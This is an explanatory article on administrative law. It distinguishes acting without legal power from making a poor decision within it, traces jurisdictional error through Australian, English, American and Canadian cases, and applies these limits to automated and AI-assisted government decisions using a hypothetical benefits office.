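# Legal authority and correctness in government decisions made by AI

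## What it means for an official to have power to decide

Administrative law controls how public bodies treat the people they deal with. Much of it concerns decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a visa, keeps a disability payment or loses a licence. An official may make such a decision without the legal power to do so, or may have the power and use it badly. Lawyers have long distinguished these failures because different bodies correct them and they have different consequences. The distinction also applies to the growing share of this work that agencies now pass to software. The best-known case of an agency neglecting it is Robodebt, an Australian scheme in which automated calculations produced unlawful welfare debts.

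### Where the power comes from

An official acting as an official needs a law that permits the act, whereas a private citizen may do whatever the law does not forbid. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), a UK Government Legal Department handbook for civil servants, says that a department acts *ultra vires* (Latin for "beyond the powers"), and so unlawfully, if it lacks the legal power to do what it intends. A few British powers still come from the Royal Prerogative, a remnant of the Crown's own authority. Most of the rest are statutory. A statutory power is a legal ability, granted by an act of parliament or congress, to change someone's rights or duties.

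Whether an official has the power to make a decision is a separate question from whether the decision is good policy, as a dispute over US tariffs shows. In 2025 President Trump put a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, relying on a 1977 emergency act that lets a president "regulate" importation. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that the act gives no power to impose tariffs. They did not base the holding on whether the tariffs were wise. "We claim no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs," Chief Justice Roberts wrote, in a passage that two other justices joined. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought the President could have imposed most or all of the same tariffs under other statutes. The majority declined to speculate about that, but noted that those statutes have their own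 conditions, such as prior findings by an agency and caps on amount and duration. If Kavanaugh was right, a tariff that was unlawful under the 1977 act could have been lawful under another statute.

### What a statute fixes

Paul Miller, the New South Wales Ombudsman, investigates complaints about the state's agencies. He writes in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?* (2023) that a decision is properly authorised when there is a legal power to make it, the person making it holds that power, and the decision stays within the power's scope. The holder must be a legal person, either a human being or an entity such as a statutory corporation. A computer program is neither, so on his account it cannot hold a power that parliament grants in the ordinary way.

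Statutes typically settle who may decide, about whom, on what facts, by what steps and with what possible outcomes. Each of these conditions is an authority limit. Suppose a benefits office's governing act says the commissioner may cancel a person's weekly payment if that person's income exceeds $600 a week, but only after giving 14 days' written notice and considering any reply. The commissioner may decide, and only about someone who receives the payment. That person's income must actually exceed $600 a week. The commissioner must give written notice, wait 14 days and consider any reply. The commissioner can then cancel the payment or leave it unchanged, but cannot halve it or add a fine, however sensible that might look in a given case.

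No commissioner can read every file, so the act also allows delegation, in which the holder of a power formally authorises someone else to exercise it. In practice, the commissioner signs a document naming the officers or positions that may cancel payments. An officer whom the document doesn't cover has no power to cancel them, however experienced that officer is.

The word "may" gives the commissioner discretion, a choice among several lawful outcomes. If the act said "must", the commissioner would have to cancel once the conditions were met. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, treats both "may" and broad standards such as "fit and proper person" as signs of discretion. Where there is discretion, the decision-maker also chooses how much weight each circumstance deserves, so the facts alone do not determine the outcome.

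The limits of an official's authority are only as clear as the drafting of the law that sets them. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel writes the federal government's bills, and its *Instructor Guidance Note—Administrative decisions* (2025) warns departments against wide and ill-defined powers. One example is a discretion that depends on the official being satisfied that somebody has "appropriate training", which is harder to check than whether somebody has an income of $600.

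### Two kinds of review

In judicial review, a court checks whether a decision was lawful but does not remake it. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) said the court usually asks whether the procedure was fair, whether the decision-maker stayed within the legal limits of the power, whether the decision fell outside the range of reasonable responses and, in some cases, whether it was proportionate. Judges ordinarily hear no witnesses, since they seldom need to resolve disputed facts. That makes judicial review an awkward way to find out whether someone earned $590 or $610, although a court may have to settle the figure when the power itself depends on it.

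The ground of unreasonableness allows a court to consider the substance of a decision, but the bar is very high, and the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes successful challenges on this ground as rare. Even if a claimant wins, the public body may be able to make the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully, according to *Judicial review*, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's official explanation for the public in England and Wales.

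In merits review, a tribunal or official reviews a decision afresh and can replace it with a better one. The classic Australian account is the Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999). The reviewer reconsiders the facts, the law and the policy in the original decision-maker's place, and arrives at the "correct and preferable" decision. A decision is "correct" if it complies with the law, and "preferable" if it is the best of the lawful options on the facts. Where an act attaches an automatic result to certain facts, the Council thought a reviewer could examine only whether those facts occurred. A tribunal could therefore look only at the income and the other conditions if the benefits act uses "must", but could also ask whether cancelling was a good idea if the act uses "may".

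Far more people use merits review than judicial review. Justice Duncan Kerr, a former president of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced in October 2024, estimated that thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of Australians use judicial review each year, while hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions use merits review. On drafting policy, OPC advises that decisions likely to harm a person's rights or interests should generally be open to merits review. In Britain, an appeal to a tribunal often serves a similar purpose.

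Judicial review exists to catch decisions made without power, and merits review to catch poor ones, but the two overlap. In *Merits Review and Judicial Review*, the legal scholar Peter Cane argued that the differences are less stark than most lawyers suppose, and even suggested that merits review might be judicial review in disguise. He has a point, since a tribunal that reconsiders the law as well as the facts can detect a missing notice just as a court can. But while a tribunal can often repair an unlawful decision, a court will not ordinarily replace a lawful but poor decision with a better one.

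### Four decisions at the benefits office

An official who acts outside a limit on their authority commits a breach of authority, even if the outcome is right. In Australian law, a breach that deprives a decision of legal force is called a jurisdictional error. A mistake within authority is a wrong or poor decision that the official had the power to make. A decision can be inside or outside the official's power, and its outcome can be right or wrong, which gives the four combinations in the table. In the table, "right" means the outcome that a careful officer would choose on the true facts.

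| | Right outcome | Wrong outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Ruth has a new permanent job at $900 a week. An officer with a delegation sends the notice, waits 14 days, hears nothing and cancels her payment. | Tomas earns $640 a week because of overtime that is about to end. The officer sends the notice, reads his reply explaining this, gives it little weight and cancels. Tomas has to reapply within days. |
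| Not authorised | Ines also has a permanent job at $900 a week. The office cancels her payment the same afternoon and sends no notice. | Karl earns $450 a week. The office confuses him with a namesake on a higher wage and cancels his payment without notice. |

Tomas's case is the one for merits review. The officer held the power, followed the steps and considered the reply, and another reasonable officer might have done the same. A court would probably leave the decision alone, while a tribunal could restore the payment simply because that was the better choice. His case involves discretion rather than a factual error because this act makes an income above $600 a condition of the power, so a false figure, like the one in Karl's file, puts the cancellation outside the power. If the act had said "if the commissioner is satisfied that income exceeds $600", an honest error about the figure might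 have counted as a mistake within authority.

The office had every fact right in Ines's case, but the act gives nobody the power to cancel a payment without notice. If the office had sent the letter, she might have had nothing to say, and her payment would have stopped two weeks later. Even so, the Institute for Government explains that a court can overturn a decision if the official failed to give someone a required chance to make representations first. Courts sometimes withhold a remedy if the breach made no difference. If the court overturns the cancellation, the office can send the letter, wait 14 days and cancel the payment lawfully.

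A missing letter is only one way an officer can reach the right outcome without power. An officer who cancels Ruth's payment after perfect notice, but without a delegation, has done the same. Such cases are hard to spot from inside an agency. If the office asked its best officers to redo a sample of old files on the true facts, and then counted how often their answers matched the original ones, it would flag Tomas's and Karl's cases but record Ines's as a success because the outcomes matched.

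### What the software does

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software, from fixed rules to AI models, to make official decisions or materially shape them. The OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) covers systems that make a decision, recommend one, support the person deciding, summarise material for them, or find facts by matching data. For questions about the power to decide, it helps to distinguish between systems that recommend (a person still decides), decide (their output settles the matter) and execute (they carry out the decision, for example by stopping a payment).

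The oldest type of program is the fixed-rule calculator. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, describes these programs as following rules that humans wrote in advance, and gives welfare eligibility as an example. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites a system that calculates a payment rate from a formula in legislation. In the benefits office, a few lines of code would compare each income with $600. A calculator decides if nobody reviews the result before it takes legal effect, and it also executes if the result goes straight into the payment run.

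A statistical risk score works differently, because the system infers its rules from past data. Ng's example is Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, an American tool that picks out child-welfare cases with a high probability of serious injury or death. Sales mentions two British examples, a Home Office tool that gave visa applications a risk rating and an algorithm the Department for Work and Pensions used to choose which welfare claims to investigate. A risk score normally serves as a recommendation about where staff should look. The benefits office, for example, might use one to find people who probably have undeclared wages. But a recommendation can strongly influence a decision, and according to Sales, the visa ratings significantly affected the outcome of applications.

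Language models can summarise a file, propose an outcome and write the reasons for it. US federal agencies reported nine times as many uses of generative AI in 2024 as in 2023, according to Government Accountability Office figures in the Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence*. *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025), an essay on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses referees in Nevada who rule on unemployment-benefit appeals, and raises the concern that overworked officials can simply rubber-stamp recommendations. This is more worrying because these models tend to produce plausible but inaccurate text, as *Administrative decision-making with generative AI* (2026) points out. Formally, a model that drafts decisions only recommends them, but if the officer signs whatever it drafts, the model is in effect making the decision.

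An agent is a language model with access to other systems, so it can act as well as write. At the benefits office, an agent could look up Ines's wages, send the notice, read her reply and stop the payment. It can recommend, decide and execute in one run, depending on the permissions the office has given it.

A system's sophistication is therefore a poor guide to its legal risk. Miller similarly argues that, in administrative law generally, what a technology does matters more than what it is. The $600 comparison is trivial software, but it can end someone's income if the office connects it to the payment system, which a far more capable model that only drafts letters cannot do. If an agent stops a payment without an officer's involvement, it is also unclear who legally cancelled it, because the act names only the commissioner and the commissioner's delegates. OPC's position is that a system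 that itself makes a decision under legislation needs express legislative authority.

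## Acting outside a legal power and making a mistake within it

An official who fails to meet a legal condition has made an error, but the decision may still stand. For almost two centuries, judges in common-law countries have used "jurisdiction", meaning the scope of the authority a law confers, to separate errors that invalidate a decision from errors that don't. They have never agreed for long on how to distinguish the two, and some countries no longer make the distinction.

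Under the early English rule, as Lord Denman held in *R v Bolton* (1841), a magistrate's jurisdiction depended on the nature of the charge and not on whether the charge was true. A magistrate with power to try theft could therefore convict an innocent person of theft without exceeding that power. Lord Reid expressed the same idea in an extradition case of the 1960s: "If he has jurisdiction to go right he has jurisdiction to go wrong." The High Court of Australia reviewed this history in *Kirk v Industrial Court (NSW)* (2010) and traced the difficulty to a conflict between senior judges' desire for lower bodies to obey the law and their desire for disputes to end.

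A change in record-keeping sharpened the conflict. Magistrates once had to write the evidence into the record of a conviction, and a higher court could quash the conviction for any legal error visible there. In 1848 a statute introduced a standard form that left the evidence out. Anyone challenging a conviction then had to find an error they could describe as jurisdictional.

### A commission that asked the wrong question

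Egypt seized the property of Anisminic, an English mining company, during the Suez crisis in 1956 and sold it to an Egyptian state body. Egypt later paid Britain £27.5 million to settle such claims, and the Foreign Compensation Commission was responsible for dividing the money. The fund's rules required the original owner and any "successor in title" to be British. The Commission rejected Anisminic's claim because it considered the Egyptian buyer the company's successor in title. The act governing the Commission barred anyone from questioning its determinations in court.

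In *Anisminic v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1969), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for Anisminic by three to two. The majority read the rules as making a successor's nationality relevant only when the successor was the claimant. Anisminic was claiming as the original owner, so the Commission had rejected its claim on a ground that the rules did not contain. The Commission had power to decide only the questions that the rules set, and it had acted outside that power by deciding a different one. Its rejection was therefore a nullity. The clause barring court review protected determinations, and the majority did not regard a nullity as a determination.

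This is hard to reconcile with *Bolton*. The Commission plainly had the authority to begin its inquiry, and lost it partway through by misreading a rule. If misreading a rule can remove authority, it seems that any legal error could.

### Australia keeps the distinction

Australian judges accepted much of this reasoning for administrative bodies, but not the conclusion that every legal error makes a decision invalid. *Craig v South Australia* (1995) began with a criminal trial that a District Court judge halted because the accused could not afford a lawyer. The prosecution asked a higher court to quash the order. The High Court held that any legal mistake the judge had made was within jurisdiction, because a court ordinarily has authority to decide the legal questions in a case, even wrongly.

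An administrative tribunal ordinarily has no such authority. Under *Craig*, a tribunal exceeds its powers if an error of law causes it to identify the wrong issue, ask itself the wrong question, ignore relevant material or rely on irrelevant material, and the error affects its decision.

The same reasoning applies to officials in an agency. Suppose an officer at the benefits office adds a partner's wages to a claimant's own before comparing the total with $600. The act refers to the person's income, so the officer has asked the wrong question, much as the Commission did in *Anisminic*. The officer who cancelled Tomas's payment asked the right question but gave Tomas's explanation little weight, which is a mistake within authority.

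*Kirk* extended the doctrine and gave it a constitutional role. A farm manager in New South Wales died in March 2001 after driving an all-terrain vehicle off a formed road (Finn 2010). The state's Industrial Court convicted the company that owned the farm, and its director, Kirk, of workplace safety offences. The charges did not identify any precaution the defendants should have taken, so the defendants could not properly argue the statutory defence that the precaution was impracticable. The prosecution also called Kirk as its own witness. Both sides had agreed to this, but the rules of evidence forbid it even with consent.

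A state statute allowed appeals to the Industrial Court's own Full Bench but barred every other court from reviewing its decisions. The High Court still quashed the convictions. It held that the Industrial Court had no power to convict people without identifying the offending act, or to run a trial in breach of those rules of evidence. The judges reasoned that a state parliament cannot stop its Supreme Court from correcting jurisdictional errors, because that role is part of what the Constitution means by a Supreme Court. The court had already reached a similar conclusion about federal officials in *Plaintiff S157/2002 v Commonwealth* (2003). Finn concluded that, throughout Australia, whether a decision could be reviewed would now depend on whether it involved a jurisdictional error.

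The judges in *Kirk* relied heavily on the concept of jurisdictional error but thought it neither necessary nor possible to define its full extent. They treated the errors listed in *Craig* as examples.

### Errors that could not have mattered

Sorwar Hossain, a Bangladeshi citizen, applied for an Australian partner visa in 2015. He had to apply within 28 days of his last visa ending, unless there were compelling reasons to waive the deadline, and he was nearly ten years late. He also had to have no debts to the Commonwealth, unless he had arranged to pay them. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against him on both conditions. It made an error of law about the deadline, because it considered whether there were compelling reasons when he applied rather than when it made its decision. It made no error about the debt. Hossain admitted that he owed the money and had not arranged to pay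 it, and the tribunal did not believe that he meant to.

The High Court held in *Hossain v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2018) that the error was not jurisdictional. The tribunal had to refuse the visa because of the debt alone, so a correct approach to the deadline could not have changed the result. Three of the five judges said that courts should ordinarily read a statute as containing a "threshold of materiality", so that not every breach of its conditions deprives a decision of force. Justice Nettle added that some errors should count as jurisdictional regardless of their effect on the result, such as an unfair hearing that fails to respect a person's dignity.

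After *Hossain*, failure to comply with a statutory condition is not always a jurisdictional error in Australia. An official can fail to meet a condition and still act with authority, and the decision then has legal force. Raad (2019) objected in a case note, *Hossain v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection*, that the court's reliance on the facts went beyond established principles of statutory interpretation. The objection has some merit, since the same breach of the same section can now invalidate a decision about one person but not a decision about another.

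The judges later disagreed, at times sharply, about how the threshold worked, according to *New Material*, a post on the public-law blog Administrative Law Matters. They settled on a common account in *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024). The applicant was a Vietnamese man who had lived in Australia since 1997 and lost his visa after several drug convictions. In deciding whether to restore it, the tribunal had to weigh the matters listed in a ministerial direction, and it misapplied three of them. For instance, it found that he had reoffended after being warned about the consequences for his visa, although there was no evidence of a formal or written warning.

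The Federal Court judges who heard his appeal accepted that the tribunal had erred but thought it would have reached the same result anyway. The High Court of Australia disagreed with their method. An applicant has to prove that an error occurred and that the decision could realistically have been different without it, but not that it would have been. The tribunal had weighed the seriousness of the man's crimes against considerations such as his family ties. A judge could be sure of the same result only by repeating that exercise, which would be merits review. The court also confirmed that some errors, such as bias or an unreasonable result, need no separate proof of effect.

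These two cases suggest that the threshold matters most where a statute leaves little choice. Hossain failed a condition that left the tribunal only one lawful outcome, whereas the tribunal in *LPDT* had to balance several considerations. The case of Ines, whose payment the benefits office cancelled without notice, is closer to *LPDT*. The act in her case uses "may", so she could have asked the commissioner to leave the payment in place, and a court would struggle to find that her reply could not have mattered. If the act used "must" and nobody disputed her $900 a week, notice could not have changed the outcome. A court might then uphold the cancellation, unless it read the notice requirement as essential in every case.

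### Facts that a court decides for itself

Courts in judicial review usually leave findings of fact to the official. The exception is a jurisdictional fact, one that must exist before the official can use the power. If a court accepted the official's finding on such a fact, an official could gain power by being wrong about it.

The leading Australian case is *Corporation of the City of Enfield v Development Assessment Commission* (2000). A waste company wanted consent for a treatment plant in Adelaide. The law barred the Commission from consenting to a "non-complying" development. In this area, that category included "special industry", which roughly meant industry likely to produce offensive fumes or smells. The Commission classified the plant as general industry and consented, and the local council sued. The trial judge heard evidence and decided that the plant was special industry. A state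 appeal court thought he should have deferred to the Commission.

The High Court held that the classification was a jurisdictional fact. The trial judge therefore had to decide it independently, and could hear evidence that the Commission had never seen. Judges may still give weight to an agency's opinion, particularly on a technical matter within its expertise, but the opinion does not bind them. A court may have to decide a jurisdictional fact even when doing so calls for some judgment, as classifying the plant did.

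Some factual conditions in a statute are not jurisdictional facts. The planning lawyer Josie Walker describes a case in which the New South Wales Court of Appeal held that a multi-level house's compliance with a local height limit was not a jurisdictional fact, so a council's innocent mistake about height would not by itself invalidate its consent. The difference from *Enfield* comes from how the judges read the legislation. Ease of measurement doesn't explain it, since height is easier to measure than offensiveness.

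Parliament can also make the official's state of mind the condition. Under the visa law in *Hossain*, the minister had to grant a visa if satisfied that the applicant met the criteria, and to refuse it otherwise, so the jurisdictional fact was the minister's satisfaction. In such a case, a court asks whether the minister, or the tribunal in the minister's place, formed that view reasonably and on a correct understanding of the law. It does not decide for itself whether the applicant met the criteria. At the benefits office, where the income itself is the condition, a court could examine Karl's payslips. If the condition were the commissioner's satisfaction instead, the court would have to concentrate on how the office came to confuse him with someone else.

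English judges draw a similar distinction in different terms. *R (A) v Croydon London Borough Council* (2009) concerned young asylum seekers whom councils had assessed as adults and therefore refused the services owed to children. *Turning the Page* (McCue, 2021) sets out Baroness Hale's reasoning that deciding whether a child is "in need" requires several value judgments, which the act leaves to the council. She reasoned that a court can decide whether a person is under 18, because that question has a right or wrong answer.

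### What turns on the label

Australian officials cancelled Rajiv Bhardwaj's student visa in 1998, and he asked the Immigration Review Tribunal to review the decision. On the evening before the hearing, his agent sent a fax saying that Bhardwaj was ill and asking for another date. The fax never reached the tribunal member, who upheld the cancellation on the ground that Bhardwaj had offered no explanation. When the tribunal discovered its oversight, it gave him a hearing, accepted his explanation and restored the visa. The minister argued that the tribunal had no power to decide the case again after its first decision.

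The High Court rejected that argument in *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Bhardwaj* (2002). *What people think Bhardwaj means*, a commentary by the law firm Clayton Utz, identifies the passage that lawyers quote most often, in which Justices Gaudron and Gummow treated a decision involving jurisdictional error as "no decision at all" in law. On that view, the tribunal still had a duty to review the cancellation and was free to do so.

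An agency can therefore sometimes redo a decision that it had no power to make in the way it did, but it ordinarily cannot reopen a valid one just because it has changed its mind. Correcting a mistake within authority normally requires merits review, an appeal or a statutory power to reconsider. Chief Justice Gleeson agreed with the result in *Bhardwaj*, but he observed that people need to know where they stand and doubted that the tribunal could discard a decision whenever it became convinced that it had acted unfairly. He agreed with the result because the tribunal had meant to hear Bhardwaj but, through a clerical slip, had failed to conduct the review at all.

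An invalid decision may still have practical effect because nobody challenges it, or because a court uses its discretion to refuse a remedy. According to *Hossain*, a decision outside jurisdiction is still a decision in fact and may have some status in law. Ines's payment stops on the day the office cancels it, even if a court later finds the cancellation invalid.

Australian parliaments can exclude judicial review of legal errors within jurisdiction but not of jurisdictional errors, which is the main reason Australia still needs the distinction. *In defence of jurisdictional error* (Jagot, 2022), a speech by a Federal Court judge who later joined the High Court and co-wrote the *LPDT* judgment, points out that before a decision takes effect, a court may be able to restrain a legal error of any kind because there is still time to cure it. Once officials have carried the decision out, the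 court can only invalidate it or let it stand.

### England, the United States and Canada

English judges eventually read *Anisminic* broadly, to mean that a legal error affecting a decision takes it outside the official's power. In *R v Hull University Visitor, ex parte Page* (1993), the House of Lords reasoned that this follows because Parliament gives officials power on the basis that they will apply the law correctly. The House made an exception in that case, which concerned a dismissed lecturer. It left the final interpretation of a university's internal rules to the university's "visitor", an official who traditionally settled such disputes.

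This approach leaves clauses that exclude the courts with very little effect. In *R (Privacy International) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2019), a campaign group challenged the tribunal's ruling about warrants for computer hacking by the intelligence services. The statute provided that no court could question the tribunal's decisions, including those about its own jurisdiction. But the UK Supreme Court held, by four to three, that the clause did not prevent judicial review of a legal error.

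Parliament has since revived something like the older distinction for one kind of case. Under the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, the Upper Tribunal, a senior appeal body, does not exceed its powers through any error it makes in refusing someone permission to appeal to it. Courts can still intervene if there was no valid application or the tribunal was improperly constituted, which fits Lord Denman's approach. They can also intervene if the tribunal acted in bad faith or in fundamental breach of natural justice.

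The American debate has been about whether courts should defer to an agency's view of its own jurisdiction. *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013) concerned the Federal Communications Commission's time limits, of 90 and 150 days, for local governments to decide applications to put up mobile-phone masts. At the time, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The cities argued that this deference should not extend to questions of jurisdiction. Justice Scalia, for the majority, called the line between jurisdictional and other questions a mirage. He reasoned that Congress prescribes both what agencies may do and how they may do it, so an agency exceeds its authority when it breaks either kind of rule. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that a court must first decide for itself whether Congress had given the agency power to interpret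 the provision.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, as they did in the 2026 tariff case. The Court accepted that some statutes give agencies discretion, for example to decide what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges must then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Scalia's refusal to recognise a separate class of jurisdictional questions is still good law, but the cities would now get the independent ruling they wanted.

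Canada's Supreme Court abandoned the category of "true questions of jurisdiction", which judges had been willing to decide for themselves but had found difficult to identify, in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. A registrar cancelled his citizenship certificate by applying an exception for the children of a foreign government's representatives and employees. Canadian courts now presume that they should ask only whether a decision was reasonable, even when it concerns the limits of the decision-maker's own power. They still decide some matters for themselves, including constitutional questions and disputes over where one administrative body's powers end and another's begin.

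An agency cannot set its own limits. If a statute's wording is clear enough to leave only one reasonable reading, an official who adopts another will lose. The registrar lost because she had not justified applying the exception to people without diplomatic privileges and immunities.

### Whether the label explains anything

Critics say that judges call an error "jurisdictional" once they have decided to intervene, and that the label does not help them decide. The judges in *Kirk* came close to agreeing. They adopted the American scholar Louis Jaffe's view that the word "simply expresses the gravity of the error", and quoted the Australian Geoffrey Sawer's remark that the question is ultimately one of policy, not logic. McCue similarly complains that English judges can avoid intervening by calling an issue one of fact rather than law. The litigation in *Hossain* also supports the critics.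 The first court found a jurisdictional error. Two of the three judges on appeal agreed that the error was jurisdictional but thought the tribunal had kept its authority anyway. The High Court called that reasoning contradictory and found no jurisdictional error.

Jagot replies that a question can be difficult without being a matter of taste. Judges use established principles for reading statutes to decide whether the legislature intended a particular error to invalidate the decision. She adds that an appeal court defers to a trial judge's discretionary choices but not to that judge's reading of a statute, which would be odd if interpretation were a form of discretion. This is a fair answer to the accusation that judges do as they please. It is less helpful to an official who wants to know in advance whether a decision will stand, since experienced judges still reached different answers in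 *Hossain* despite these principles.

McDonald (2019), in *Jurisdictional Error as Conceptual Totem*, accepts the critics' premise but still finds the label useful. He describes jurisdictional error as "pivotal" but not "central". Important consequences depend on it, such as which remedies are available and whether parliament can exclude the courts. But the limits of a decision-maker's authority have to be worked out from the statute and from other principles, such as fairness, because the idea of limited authority doesn't supply them. McDonald's account fits the cases best. Even Jagot, who considers the doctrine fundamental, says that it identifies the question to ask of a statute and that the answer has to come from somewhere else.

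*Administrative Jurisdiction*, an Oxford thesis by Ryu (2023), tries to supply the missing test. Ryu asks whether an error is of a kind that *could* arise at the outset of a case. This modifies the idea in *Bolton* that jurisdictional errors do arise at the outset, so that the test also covers an official who takes a bribe halfway through. He excludes matters tangential to the purpose of the inquiry, such as a failure to give the decision-makers a lunch to which they are legally entitled. The test relies on a distinction between reasons that bear on what to decide and reasons that bear on whether this person should be deciding at all.

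Under Ryu's test, an officer who has no delegation commits a jurisdictional error. Some failures to give a fair hearing are not jurisdictional errors, but a court could still correct them as unlawful uses of a power that the official had. Only a jurisdictional error would make the decision a nullity, which would affect later decisions that depend on it. In court, an agency could offer new reasons to show that it had the power, but would have to defend its use of the power with the reasons it gave at the time. The test is clearer than anything in the case law, but it departs a long way from current English law and from Australian law on fair hearings, and judges would still have to argue about what is tangential.

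Ryu's distinction between having a power and using it still appears in English law after *Page*. When the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the government had unlawfully suspended Parliament, it started from the premise that courts can always review the extent of a prerogative power but may not be able to review how ministers use it. Ryu agrees with the judges that the distinction exists but thinks they misapplied it by treating an unreasonable suspension as one that exceeded the power.

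For most purposes, England, the United States and Canada no longer divide legal errors into two classes. They still distinguish a decision that breaks the law from a lawful decision that someone else would have made differently. An officer without a delegation could not validly cancel Ruth's payment in any of the four countries. A court in any of them would probably uphold Tomas's cancellation, because the act left the choice to the commissioner.

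## Limits on power that depend on how the decision was reasoned

A clerk could check most of the limits in the benefits office's act, such as whether the officer holds a delegation and whether the letter went out 14 days before the cancellation. The duty to consider Tomas's reply is harder to check, because the file can show that the reply arrived but not whether the officer considered it. Many other limits on official power also concern the reasoning behind a decision. An official must consider the factors the statute requires, ignore those it forbids, have some evidence for the decision, give a fair hearing, keep an open mind when applying policy and reach a rational result.

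These limits are the main difficulty in separating legal authority from quality of judgment. To decide whether the officer had the power to cancel, a court must examine the officer's reasoning, which is also where poor judgment shows up. The two questions are still different, since an official can respect every one of these limits and decide badly. But a single faulty AI summary can lead an official to exceed their power or to use it badly.

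### What the officer must consider and ignore

An official must consider whatever the statute expressly or implicitly requires them to consider. The officer who gave little weight to Tomas's overtime still considered it. But if a language model had summarised Tomas's reply as "claimant objects" and the officer had read only the summary, the officer would have failed to consider the reply. The officer would then have exceeded their authority, even though the outcome would be the same and the file might look identical.

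The Home Office runs this risk in asylum cases. One of its AI tools summarises interview transcripts for caseworkers, and another answers their questions about conditions in claimants' home countries. Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, commissioned a legal opinion on such tools from three barristers, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). They see no problem if a caseworker uses the summaries as an aid but also properly considers all the source material. If the caseworker relies on a summary that omits something relevant, they think the Home Office cannot defend the decision by saying that the tool took the point into account. The responsible minister told Parliament that the summarising tool is an aid and that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026). The Home Office says caseworkers must still review the full transcript, but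 the barristers could find no clear guidance or technical measure to ensure this.

An agency can check in advance that a tool receives the whole reply and that the officer's screen shows the original beside the summary. Software can also block a cancellation until the officer has opened the reply. None of these measures proves that the officer thought about the reply, so that part of the check has to wait for the written reasons.

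Officials must also ignore what the statute excludes. A risk score that counted a partner's wages would break this rule at the benefits office. Machine learning makes relevance harder to judge because it works by finding correlations. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, mentions a marketing company's finding that HP Sauce was the favourite brand of people who voted for Brexit. If a decision depended on how a person had voted, a model might predict the vote quite well from shopping habits. Most people would still think it wrong to base any decision about someone on the sauce they buy. Williams expects the law of relevance to need considerable refinement before it can deal with such cases.

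An agency can inspect the inputs to a score before using it. When a language model reads whole files, removing forbidden material beforehand is safer than telling the model to disregard it. Other details in the file may still act as a proxy for the removed material, and the agency may discover this only by comparing outcomes across many cases.

### Some evidence for the finding

A finding of fact must have at least some evidence to support it, and the finding about a warning in *LPDT* had none. English courts can also overturn a decision that rests on a material error of fact. If the fact is jurisdictional, the court decides for itself whether the fact exists.

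Suppose a model recommends cancelling Karl's payment and cites a payslip that doesn't exist. If the officer relies only on that payslip, the finding has no evidence to support it. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) describes a similar case in Canada. An adjudicator relied on a "phantom" citation in deciding to take away a man's refugee status, and a Federal Court judge said that this undermined the decision. The legal defect would be the same whether a person or a model had invented the citation.

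The requirement that a finding have some supporting evidence is the easiest limit on reasoning to check during the decision. A program can confirm that each cited document is on the file and contains the quoted figure before anyone signs the decision. Someone still has to judge whether the document supports the finding. If it supports the finding only weakly, the objection is usually a matter for merits review.

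### A fair hearing

The person affected must know the case against them and have a real chance to answer it, and the decision-maker must not have a stake in the result. Williams points out that "bias" here means a vested interest, so a model that performs worse for one ethnic group is not biased in this legal sense, though using it may breach equality law.

Software can confirm that the letter went out and that 14 days have passed, but it is harder to check whether the letter contained enough information. If Ruth learns only that a computer gave her a high risk score, she has nothing to respond to. In a 2015 case about prisoners, the UK Supreme Court held that a right to make representations is largely valueless to someone who doesn't know the substance of the case. Williams infers that where the law requires an agency to disclose at least the gist of the case, as it often does when liberty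 is at stake, the agency probably can't use a system too opaque to provide it.

The barristers advising Open Rights Group argue that asylum seekers have a right to know that AI is summarising their interviews and to see the summary, since they are well placed to correct it. The Home Office could reply that a summary resembles a caseworker's private notes, and that claimants can already correct the interview record. That reply is persuasive only if caseworkers read the record. If they read the summary instead, the claimant's corrections to the record play no part in the decision.

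### Rigid policies and rubber stamps

An agency may adopt a policy on how to use a discretion, but it must be willing to listen to someone who has a reason for an exception. Lawyers call a refusal to listen "fettering" the discretion. The benefits office would fetter its discretion if it told officers to cancel payments whenever the model recommended it. Anyone who read that instruction could identify the breach before any payments stopped.

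Sales thinks a human decision made with AI can be lawful if the person exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the result, and considered all the relevant data. He also warns against treating every consistent system as rigid, because courts increasingly value the consistent application of policy. An agency can check the workflow to see whether officers have the authority to disagree, but officers may not use it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found that most employers it looked at regarded their automated recruitment tools as decision support, while the evidence indicated that the tools were in practice making the decisions alone.

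Officers may defer to a system without being told to. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much and stop looking for other information. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, suggest several legal arguments based on it. An officer who follows a prompt and overlooks everything else may have ignored relevant considerations. One who follows it without thinking it through may have fettered their discretion, and one who never looks into the facts may have breached the duty to inquire. An officer may also take an irrelevant matter into account by using an output for a purpose it wasn't meant for, such as cancelling payments based on a score designed to select files for investigation.

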